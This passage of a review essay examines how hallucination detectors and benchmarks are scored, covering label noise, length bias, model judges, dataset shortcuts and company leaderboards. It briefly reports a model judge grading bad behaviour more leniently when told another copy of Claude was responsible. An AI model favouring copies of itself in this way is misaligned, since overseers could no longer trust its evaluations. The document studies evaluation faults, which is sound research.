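Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six types of metric over four datasets and 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The metrics ranged from word overlap to classifiers trained to spot unsupported answers. They also included a model judge, identified in the main text as GPT-4, although it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

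The judge was the only metric whose agreement with the human labels they considered consistent. They measured agreement with a weighted F1, on which guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56. The judge averaged 0.74 over five sets of answers, ranging from 0.66 to 0.84. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three sets from Begin, a dialogue benchmark, but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two from HaluEval, no better than guessing. Two other metrics seemed to do well on parts of Begin, but only because they labeled every answer a hallucination and most of the answers in those parts were hallucinations.

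This is weaker evidence about people's judgement than it looks. The human comparison used answers that came with Begin and HaluEval, not answers from the 37 models. Begin's answers come from old models such as GPT-2. The HaluEval labels that Kulkarni and colleagues used mostly record which answers ChatGPT had been asked to falsify. They also left ROUGE out of this comparison, so their study doesn't directly test the 0.3 rule.

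The results for the 37 models better show how much the choice of metric matters. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. A metric based on similarity to the source or reference scored these refusals low, while Critic and the model judge scored them higher. Without human labels for these answers, nobody can say which metric was right. But a researcher who used only one metric could have reported that Gemma was unusually reliable or unusually bad, depending on the metric.

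### Why length bias favours some detectors

Wrong labels are less of a problem if they are random. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any detector. If the errors are related to a detector's score, they can push its AUROC up or down, and collecting more answers doesn't correct this.

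An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half in one word and half in a long sentence. It gets 30 right in each half, so length is unrelated to correctness, and a detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. Under the 0.3 rule with one-word references, all 50 long answers fail, along with the 20 short wrong ones. Only the 30 short correct answers pass. The detector ranks the 50 long failed answers above every passing answer and ties the 20 short failed answers with the passing ones. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC becomes (50 + 10)/70, or 0.86.

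Many real detectors depend on answer length without anyone intending it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces. If each has a probability of 0.9, a 5-word answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-word answer has a probability of 0.12. A detector that flags improbable answers will therefore tend to flag long ones. Dividing by length is a common remedy, but *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that even the adjusted scores remain biased. It proposes estimating how uncertainty changes with length and subtracting that trend.

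Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven ways of labelling answers. They collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers, and labels from model judges matched these human judgements best. Detectors that only measured length did well when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when the labels came from model judges.

This conflicts with the finding that length rivalled complex detectors even under a judge's labels. Both could be right, because the two studies used different models and instructions, and length may be a real warning sign in some settings. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found that length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782. A longer description contains more claims that could be wrong. For narrow questions with short answers, length was useless, with an AUROC of 0.449. Subtracting the effect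 of length would therefore make some detectors fairer to compare but make others worse at detecting hallucinations. Reporting length as a baseline is safer, because readers can then see what a detector adds.

### How far to trust model judges

Model judges usually do well in small checks. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 sampled answers about images. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a judge disagreed with a human check on fewer than 6% of 100 answers. With so few answers, the true disagreement rate could easily be twice as high. Two judges also gave identical scores in 93 of 100 cases, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because language models may share the same mistakes.

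Most of this evidence comes from questions with short reference answers, which are the easiest to score by word overlap. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) partly defends ROUGE for this reason. One of its authors judged 50 pairs of answers per dataset, and both ROUGE-L and a model judge were adequate for short answers. Long answers were much harder to score. The sample is small, but the result fits the high accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found on trivia questions.

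Judges may have a slight length bias of their own. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the correlation between a judge's errors and text length was 0.173, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation in those errors. That is probably too weak to change the ranking of detectors whose scores differ clearly, but it could matter when scores are close.

A greater danger is that the detector and the judge, both language models, may make the same errors. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the detector's score if the same model is used for both, though they expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few errors. They recommend model judges but advise researchers to check them against human judgments before using them on a new task.

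*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text from the main computational linguistics archive. In 61 of them (91%), a program decided which answers were correct, most often a model judge (26 papers). Only 14 of the 61 checked the program against human judgements.

### Whether incentives explain the cheap labels

Cost alone could explain most of the spread of cheap labels. No academic group could easily pay people to label 46,000 answers, whatever its motives. Many researchers have also adopted model judges now that these are cheap, as one would expect if price had been the main obstacle to better labels.

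Cost is still a poor reason not to check the labels, since reading 200 short answers takes an afternoon. It also doesn't justify keeping the 0.3 rule for sentence-length answers, because a better overlap rule is free. Santilli and colleagues found that human judgments agreed better with a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the answer contains the whole reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" passes despite being a full sentence, although a list of several cities that included Canberra would pass too.

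The reason may be habit, since researchers often copy an evaluation from an earlier paper, sometimes incorrectly. Janiak and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues for the 0.3 threshold, but the main text of that paper describes a model judge for sentences and an overlap threshold of 0.5 for short phrases. As with TruthfulQA, the other possible reasons are comparability and publication pressure, and it is hard to tell them apart from the outside.

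One of the six detectors, eRank, shows how such pressure could work. Janiak and colleagues had adapted it as a new way to find hallucinations. With Mistral on NQ-Open, it scored 0.925 under ROUGE labels, the best of the six, but 0.678 under the judge's labels. A team that stopped at the ROUGE score could have honestly announced a new record. Janiak and colleagues instead reported eRank as a negative result, and EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, published the paper.

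None of these studies asked researchers why they chose their labels. Some conferences publish their reviews, so one could check how often reviewers asked for ROUGE scores and how often they asked for a human check.

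## Re-tests that change the data or the kind of error

Even if a benchmark's labels are perfect, a detector can score well just because the hallucinations are unusually easy to recognise. HaluEval may well have this problem, because ChatGPT wrote most of its hallucinations on request. Several groups have tested detectors on other data, on tasks they were not trained for, and on different kinds of error. Their results conflict in places, and some of the re-tests have serious faults.

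### Why HaluEval's hallucinations were cheap

Li and colleagues reused older datasets that already had a correct answer, reply or summary for each item, so they only needed wrong ones. They described several kinds of error to ChatGPT, asked it for wrong versions, and had it pick the most plausible one. This gave them 10,000 ready-labelled hallucinations each for questions, dialogues and summaries.

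Three people judged each of HaluEval's ordinary ChatGPT replies, and about a fifth of the replies contained hallucinations, so each natural hallucination took about 15 human judgements to find. At that rate, finding 30,000 of them would have required about 460,000 judgements.

The drawback is that HaluEval's right answers come from an older dataset, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. For example, when a question asks which of two magazines started first, the right answer is just the magazine's name and the wrong answer is a full sentence. A detector could get this question right by flagging full sentences, without knowing anything about magazines. This may be why the detector that Chen and colleagues trained was almost perfect on HaluEval but much worse on RAGTruth.

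### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that faults in benchmarks explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and four of those detectors on two of the datasets with 11 other models.

They say that four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put the answers in the prompt, so a detector can pick up differences in wording. But in RAGTruth and HaluBench, they say, a model answered freely and the labels came afterwards. As a control, they scored the answers' wording alone, without a language model. The table shows the AUROC of this control and of eight detectors.

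| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (their own) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Answer expectation (their own) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Activation variance (their own) | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
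| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

SAPLMA (2023) is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled answers to recognise hallucinations in a model's internal states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed their own probe, DRIFT. A language model processes text in successive layers, and DRIFT uses the changes in internal states between four of them. SelfCheckGPT checks whether repeated answers contradict each other, without using internal states.

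Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only reliable detectors that use internal states. Both scored about 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama 3.3 and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. A simpler version of DRIFT did just as well using the same internal states without comparing layers, so the comparison, which is the new part of the design, added nothing measurable. Every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark.

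Their own table contradicts that range, since PRISM scored 0.39 on RAGTruth and activation variance scored 0.78. On the 500 RAGTruth answers they used, a detector that guessed would rarely score above 0.56, so activation variance must have picked up something real, though not necessarily hallucination. MIND's score of 0.67 on HaluBench is also well above chance for a sample of that size, although they describe it as near chance. Answer expectation beat both recommended probes on that benchmark.

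Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table meant to verify them. I'm wary of any single score from this study, although the broad differences between datasets are harder to dismiss.

### Is the data at fault, or the way people use it?

The text-only control's 0.98 is less convincing than it looks because the control compares the wording of the wrong answer with that of the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the wrong answer "Sydney" shares no words with the reference answer "Canberra", so anyone with the answer key can spot the error without knowing any geography. The control therefore shows that HaluEval's wrong answers are worded differently from the right ones, as wrong answers to short questions usually are. A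 fairer control would use only the question and one answer, like Janiak and colleagues' test of answer length.

The comparison would be fair if the detectors also had both answers. A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows a prompt that contains both, each marked as correct or hallucinated. But HaluEval stores the two answers separately, and its own test gives a model only one at a time. Any paper that put both in the prompt would have an easily fixed formatting problem, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't identify published papers that did this. They describe their own model as reading a prompt followed by a single response, so it isn't clear that even their detectors received both answers.

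Their results also fit poorly with their claim about the field. HaMI was the only one of the 14 detectors they took from earlier work that scored above 0.6 on HaluEval. Five of the six detectors that scored above 0.85 were their own designs. If the flaw had inflated published results, the published detectors should have done well on the flawed data, but most did no better than guessing.

A second test of DRIFT provides better evidence. When the model generated its own answers to HaluEval's questions, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The score would fall like this if DRIFT had relied on differences in style between authors, because style no longer separates right answers from wrong ones when the same model writes both. But the new answers also contained different errors and needed new labels, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of authorship alone. Together with the near-perfect F1 that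 Chen and colleagues obtained, the drop suggests that HaluEval's data are too easy even when researchers format them properly.

HaluBench probably shares this weakness. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's diagram, the text-only control scores about 0.50 on natural answers, but in their table it scores 0.77 on HaluBench. Patronus AI assembled HaluBench from existing question-answering datasets, including HaluEval. That would explain why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval still scored 0.73 on HaluBench, the highest transfer score between any two of the six datasets. The 0.91 on HaluBench is therefore weak evidence that SAPLMA and DRIFT can detect natural errors.

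RAGTruth's errors are natural, but the benchmark came out before Llama 3.3, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu used its existing human labels, so Llama 3.3 must have read answers written by other models. Most detectors that use internal states are meant to measure a model's uncertainty about its own answer, and reading another model's answer is closer to fact-checking. A score near 0.5 on that task is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch the model's own errors.

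### A shortcut in RAGTruth scores

Natural errors don't guarantee a fair test either. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions from supplied documents, summarizing news, and describing businesses from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that errors are much more common in the data-to-text task. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text outputs contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

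A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of the answers. ReDeEP, a leading detector that estimates how much a model relies on the source and how much on its own knowledge, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version. SAPLMA, another detector, scored 0.70.

A simplified example shows how the rule can do so well. Suppose 86 of 100 data-to-text answers and 46 of 100 summaries are hallucinated. The rule catches 86 of the 132 hallucinations (65%) and correctly passes 54 of the 68 good answers (79%). For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, here 0.72.

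A detector can easily learn this shortcut, because the data-to-text prompts present structured data in a distinctive format. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple probe that recognised this format from Llama 2's internal states with perfect accuracy. When they scored ReDeEP on each task separately, its AUROC was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text. Its combined score was 0.73, higher than its score on any single task.

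RAGTruth reported results for each task, and Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame it for the problem, which arose when later papers combined the tasks. Saving effort can't explain that choice, since scoring the tasks separately takes no extra labels and almost no extra work. Researchers who combine the tasks get a higher score, which they can compare with earlier papers that did the same. They would make the same choice whether they wanted a fair comparison or wanted to beat the earlier record, so it is at best suggestive evidence of publication pressure.

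Simple probes still found some signal within each task. A linear classifier trained on Llama 2's internal states scored 0.69 for questions, 0.66 for data-to-text and 0.64 for summaries. These scores are probably slightly too high because they come from whichever layer worked best.

The signal mostly disappeared when the data changed. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, which also asks questions about supplied passages. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP had a similar problem, although it isn't trained in the usual sense. On Dolly, another dataset with source documents, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. A detector chosen for its RAGTruth score might therefore do no better than guessing on a user's own documents.

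### Many tasks under the same conditions

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with some further tests on a 70-billion-parameter model. Each model writes its own answers, so the detectors get the internal states they were designed for. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers. The comparison excludes abstentions, so refusals aren't counted as hallucinations.

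The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. In the tool-use test, the model has to call the right software function with the right inputs. Stated confidence means asking the model how sure it is.

| Detector | Questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
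| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

A detector's score on short questions is a poor predictor of its score on other tasks. All six detectors score lower on summaries, where the best reaches only 0.67. SelfCheckGPT scores close to SAPLMA on maths but far below it on tool use. A paper that tested only short questions would not show these differences.

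These figures show how performance varies between tasks, but they don't show whether a detector trained on one task works on another. *OpenHalDet* splits each dataset into training and test sets, so SAPLMA had been trained on labelled tool calls before it scored 0.93 on others from the same dataset. A company that wanted this performance on its own task would need its own labelled examples.

The scoring also makes weak detectors look better than they are. *OpenHalDet* uses the test data to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a warning, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.40 can be reversed and given 0.60. The benefit is largest when there are few answers. A detector that guessed would average nearly 0.6 on one of the programming tests, which has only 33 answers. In practice, nobody can know which direction is right without labelled answers, and the right direction can change.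 In the tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to popular myths that models repeat very consistently.

To test transfer, Huang and Lane (2026) built *SHAM-Bench* from six existing datasets in which people had marked the exact words that were wrong. It has 6,461 answers across six tasks. The detectors take the answer and some evidence as input instead of internal states, and they are scored by F1 on the marked words.

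A detector made by training Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth scored 0.87 on RAGTruth's questions, but only 0.37 on questions without a supplied source, 0.35 on biographies and 0.40 on translations. LettuceDetect, trained on the same data, fell from 0.83 on RAGTruth's questions to 0.20 on biographies. Detectors that don't probe internal states can therefore also fail to transfer.

GPT-5-mini, which Huang and Lane only prompted to find unsupported words, was the most consistent detector, scoring between 0.40 and 0.60 on all six tasks. Its average was 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the detector trained on RAGTruth, but that detector had an advantage on the 41% of the benchmark that came from RAGTruth.

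Some of the gap between tasks may come from the scoring. On average, 4% of the words in RAGTruth's answers to questions are wrong, compared with 23% in the biographies. If a detector gets a perfect score for flagging nothing in an error-free answer, a detector that rarely flags anything will do best where errors are rare. Huang and Lane also used GPT-5 to find evidence for the open questions and biographies, which might have suited GPT-5-mini better than the older detectors.

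### Errors that rewording can fix

Kim and colleagues, whose audit found that few researchers separate confident errors from admitted doubt, also tested whether the difference affects detectors. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model got a question wrong, they repeated it in up to 30 wordings, with several sets of instructions and several settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

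They sorted the errors by how the model answered on the re-tests. If it answered correctly at least once, they called the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had access to the fact. If it was never right, they called the error a confabulation when the model never expressed doubt, and expressed uncertainty when it said at least once that it didn't know. They did not count expressed uncertainty as hallucination. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday look like a confabulation so far, though three attempts are too few to be sure.

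The mix of errors depended heavily on the instructions. With instructions only to give short answers, 62% of errors were correctable by some rewording, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The models could therefore admit ignorance in most cases where they had no access to the answer, but they rarely did so unless told to.

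One objection is that a rewording might contain a hint. Kim and colleagues checked this by measuring the probability the model assigned to the right answer under the original question and under each rewording. On average, the rewordings left that probability almost unchanged.

Luck is a bigger worry. If a model has no idea of the answer but guesses right 2% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* independent attempts is

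1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a guess has a 2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer is 18% over 10 attempts and 45% over 30, so many lucky guesses could pass as accessible knowledge. Even among the errors classed as correctable, the model typically got only 13% to 17% of the rewordings right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts can only move errors out of the confabulation category. They recommend about ten rewordings because the labels change little after that, but stable labels can still include lucky guesses.

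They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Overall, the methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than either kind of hallucination. The clearest figures come from seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. The table shows the share of cases these detectors missed.

| | Correctable errors missed | Confabulations missed | Expressed uncertainty missed |
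|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| With an invitation to admit doubt | 36% | 50% | 31% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty, and that a detector could score well by flagging answers that already warn the reader. The seven detectors varied widely, and the study tested only two fairly small models on short factual questions.

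Each label is also based on everything the model said about a question, while a detector is given only the answer to the original version. Suppose a model answers "1932" to the original question and says "I don't know" only when an instruction invites it to. Kim and colleagues would class this as expressed uncertainty, even though the original answer is confident and wrong. A detector would be right to flag that answer. Most of the expressed uncertainty in their data appeared only after they added the invitation, so some of the results they count against detectors may be correct detections of confident errors. They could check this by separating the cases by whether the original answer expressed doubt.

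The results for correcting errors are easier to interpret. Methods based on uncertainty fixed about 30% of the correctable errors they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since asking again would fix some correctable errors but no confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the confabulations. These results support the advice to try rewording a question before building a system to look up facts, because rewording is enough to fix many errors.

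### Conflicting results and the detectors that hold up

The studies disagree most clearly about SAPLMA on RAGTruth.

| Study | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | SAPLMA's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Other models | People | 0.46 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | The model under test | People | 0.75 with tasks combined, 0.55 to 0.60 within each task |
| *OpenHalDet* | The model under test | A model judge | 0.70 to 0.78 |

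The source of the answers could explain much of the difference, since SAPLMA did better when it used the internal states of the model that wrote them. The choice of tasks may also matter. A probe trained on all three RAGTruth tasks should at least learn to tell them apart, and that alone gives a score of about 0.71. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and questions, so it may have left out the data-to-text answers that make this shortcut possible. If *OpenHalDet* combined the three tasks, the shortcut may explain part of its higher scores.

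Two studies also disagree about semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues found that it had the best average of six detectors once a model judge supplied the labels. In *OpenHalDet*, it was among the weakest, averaging between 0.58 and 0.62 for the four main models. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini for labels, so the model and the judge don't obviously explain the difference. But Janiak and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted refusals as hallucinations, while *OpenHalDet* sampled five and left refusals out. With only five samples, many questions will get the same semantic entropy, which makes them harder to rank. Running both versions on the same answers would be an easy way to resolve the disagreement.

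SAPLMA has the best record. It had the highest or second-highest average in *OpenHalDet* for each of the four main models. However, it needs labelled answers from the task it is used on, and it scored only 0.55 when Dubanowska and colleagues moved it from RAGTruth to SQuAD. MIND did nearly as well in *OpenHalDet* and in principle needs no human labels, but the version Hussain and Kantarcioglu rebuilt performed much worse. Only DRIFT's designers have reported results for it. For someone with source documents but no labelled answers, a prompted model such as GPT-5-mini looks like the safest choice, although it still misses or misplaces many errors.

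SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, does as well as or better than most of its successors, which is awkward for the field. Critics would expect this if papers only had to beat older detectors on convenient data. But SAPLMA is trained on labelled answers, while many newer methods are designed to work without them, which is a harder problem and a useful one to solve.

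## Benchmarks made by companies: a comparison

Companies also make hallucination benchmarks, and companies depend much less than universities on getting papers accepted. If their benchmarks use short, easily graded questions as much as academic ones do, the pressures of academic careers are probably not the main reason for that design. This section makes a rough comparison using five well-known company tests and the results companies publish with their newest models.

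### Short questions from OpenAI and Google

Wei and colleagues wanted OpenAI's SimpleQA to be hard for models and easy to grade, so they collected questions that GPT-4 got wrong and accepted only those with a single indisputable answer. This rules out anything that needs an explanation or that experts dispute. Because they selected for GPT-4's failures, a model's score doesn't estimate how often it is wrong on ordinary questions. They also hoped the benchmark would stay relevant for several generations of models, so they cared about adoption, as academics do. Bang and colleagues suggest SimpleQA as a replacement for older question sets such as TriviaQA, which they call saturated.

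SimpleQA records abstentions, but its single-number summary still rewards a lot of guessing. That summary is an F1 score in which precision is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right and recall is the share of all questions that it gets right. If a model attempts a share *a* of the questions and gets a share *c* of them all right, the score simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a).

In the 2024 results, this formula gives GPT-4o an F1 of 0.384 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.350, although Claude scores higher under a rule that deducts a point for each wrong answer. A guess raises F1 on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so GPT-4o would have gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right.

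The main revision of OpenAI's benchmark came from a competitor, Google. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported that the benchmark had wrong labels, repeated questions and too many questions on some topics. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which left 1,000 of the 4,326 questions, and they improved the grading program's instructions. Most of the questions they dropped weren't necessarily faulty, since balancing topics means removing good questions too. The smaller set also makes scores less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error rose from about ±1.5 percentage points to about ±3.

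*SimpleQA Verified* kept the basic design of SimpleQA. About three quarters of its answers are dates, people, numbers or places, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version with an F1 of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the same model's accuracy as 54.5%. If both figures describe the same run, the F1 formula implies that Gemini attempted about 96% of the questions and answered roughly 41% of all questions incorrectly, which neither figure shows directly. The newer Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.1% accuracy.

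OpenAI has also used PersonQA, an in-house test of publicly available facts about people. It reported the results in system cards, the documents companies publish with a model to describe its tests. In April 2025, its new model o3 got 59% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 33%, while the older o1 got 47% right and had a rate of 16%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the higher hallucination rate. Keeping the questions private stops models from learning the answers in training, but it also stops outsiders from checking the labels.

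### Two rankings from AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It uses factual questions too, but subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero when a model abstains. The scale runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty with the same argument about guessing that Kalai and colleagues made.

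The *AA-Omniscience* (2025) results show how much the penalty matters. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at launch, both at 39%, and their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, each model failed to answer 61 correctly, so Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers (0.64 × 61) and GPT-5 gave about 49.

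The table adds an invented model that knows slightly less than either but answers only half of what it doesn't know.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No correct answer given, but no penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| Invented cautious model | 36 | 32 | 32 | +4 |

The invented model has the lowest accuracy but the highest net score. Real models showed a similar pattern: only three had a net score above zero at launch, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them. Only Grok 4 matched GPT-5's accuracy, so at least two of those three were less accurate than GPT-5 but had higher net scores.

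The hallucination rate can mislead when people quote it alone. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model that answers only 10 correctly, gets 18 wrong and abstains on 72 has a rate of 20%, even though it gives more false answers. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest rate on version 1.1 of the test, at 4%. That is good evidence that the model rarely makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one, but it doesn't show how much the model knows.

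Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general ranking of models. According to Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of version 5.0 of that ranking, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. Guessing often doesn't help a model under those weights, even though accuracy counts for more. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions would score 9 of the 15 available points. If it guessed on the 40 and got 10 right, its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and it would score only 6. This weighting is close to Kalai and colleagues' advice to put penalties into the tests that developers already care about.

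AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, so the model can't search the web or consult documents. The test therefore doesn't measure errors from misreading sources.

### Tests that supply a document

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding doesn't fit the simple version of the charge well. Outside contractors wrote requests about documents of up to roughly 20,000 words, and models have to write long answers that the document fully supports. Chen and colleagues found that long documents are rare in benchmarks for detectors. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples, 859 of them private.

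Model judges keep the scoring cheap. As *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) explains, they first disqualify answers that don't do what the user asked, then check whether the document supports the remaining answers. The first step stops a model from scoring well with short, evasive answers. The original judges came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the final score combines their verdicts in case any of them is biased, for example towards its own company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a small bias of this kind. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another copy of Claude was responsible.

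The contractors were told to avoid requests that need creativity, mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge. Google DeepMind (2024) says that such tasks might test advanced reasoning as well as faithfulness to the document. This is a reasonable experimental control. But medical and legal documents make up just over half of the test, and some of the worst mistakes in those fields probably involve questions that only an expert could answer. In addition, every request can be answered from its document, so the test doesn't show whether a model would admit that a document lacks the answer.

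In the revised version, Google kept the requests and replaced the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash had led the original with 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports 69.0% for the much newer Gemini 3 Pro on the revised version. Gemini probably didn't get that much worse in a year, so the new judges are probably stricter. As with the re-tests of detectors, changing who labels the answers can affect scores more than changing the model.

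Google also added three tests, which cover questions about images, facts from memory and web search. The overall score is the average of the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, but scored only 46.1% on images, so its scores on memory and search must average about 80%. Because the suite covers short facts and long documents with separate questions, it can't detect the inconsistency that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found between models' short and long answers.

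Vectara, which sells retrieval systems, has run a leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise the same set of articles, and the company's own detector, HHEM, estimates how often the summaries contain something the article doesn't support. Testing another model takes little work because the method needs no reference answers or human readers, but the ranking depends on the detector's accuracy. The leaderboard also measures only faithfulness to the article, so a summary can score well even if it repeats a false claim from the article or leaves out the main point.

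Tamber, Bao and colleagues say in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara developed a second method because current detectors are limited. The method gives a language model several human-labelled summaries of an article, then has it judge a new summary of the same article. This spreads the cost of the human labels over every later model. It partly solves the problem in the hypothetical cost comparison, where experts had to label each new model's answers.

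Vectara has also replaced the original leaderboard's articles. In *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, Awadallah and Mendelevitch describe an increase from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 longer and more complex ones. According to DEV.co, the articles run from 50 to 24,000 words and Vectara hasn't released them. The company also scores the summaries with a newer detector than the one it gives away, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the ranking.

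Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard because it builds a version of the detector into its product. The companies it ranks can benefit too. Intel republished a Vectara article, *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, that praises the low hallucination rate of a small Intel model. This fits Reiter's complaint that companies use benchmarks as marketing.

### What companies report about their newest models

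OpenAI appears to have moved away from SimpleQA, its own short-question benchmark, in its system cards. CCStartup reports that the 2025 card for GPT-5 still included it. For GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, so the improvement is 47% when counting claims and 34% when counting responses.

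The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers only ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the flagged error. It says that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

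Testing models on conversations that users flagged is much closer to what critics want, but it can favour the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 100 of 1,000 conversations, with 20 of those conversations in common. If researchers test both on the old model's 100 failures and the old model repeats every error, it will fail 100 times and the new model 20. The new model will look five times as reliable, although the two are equally good. The more of OpenAI's flagged conversations that came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the more this would help Astra. Users also can't flag errors they don't notice.

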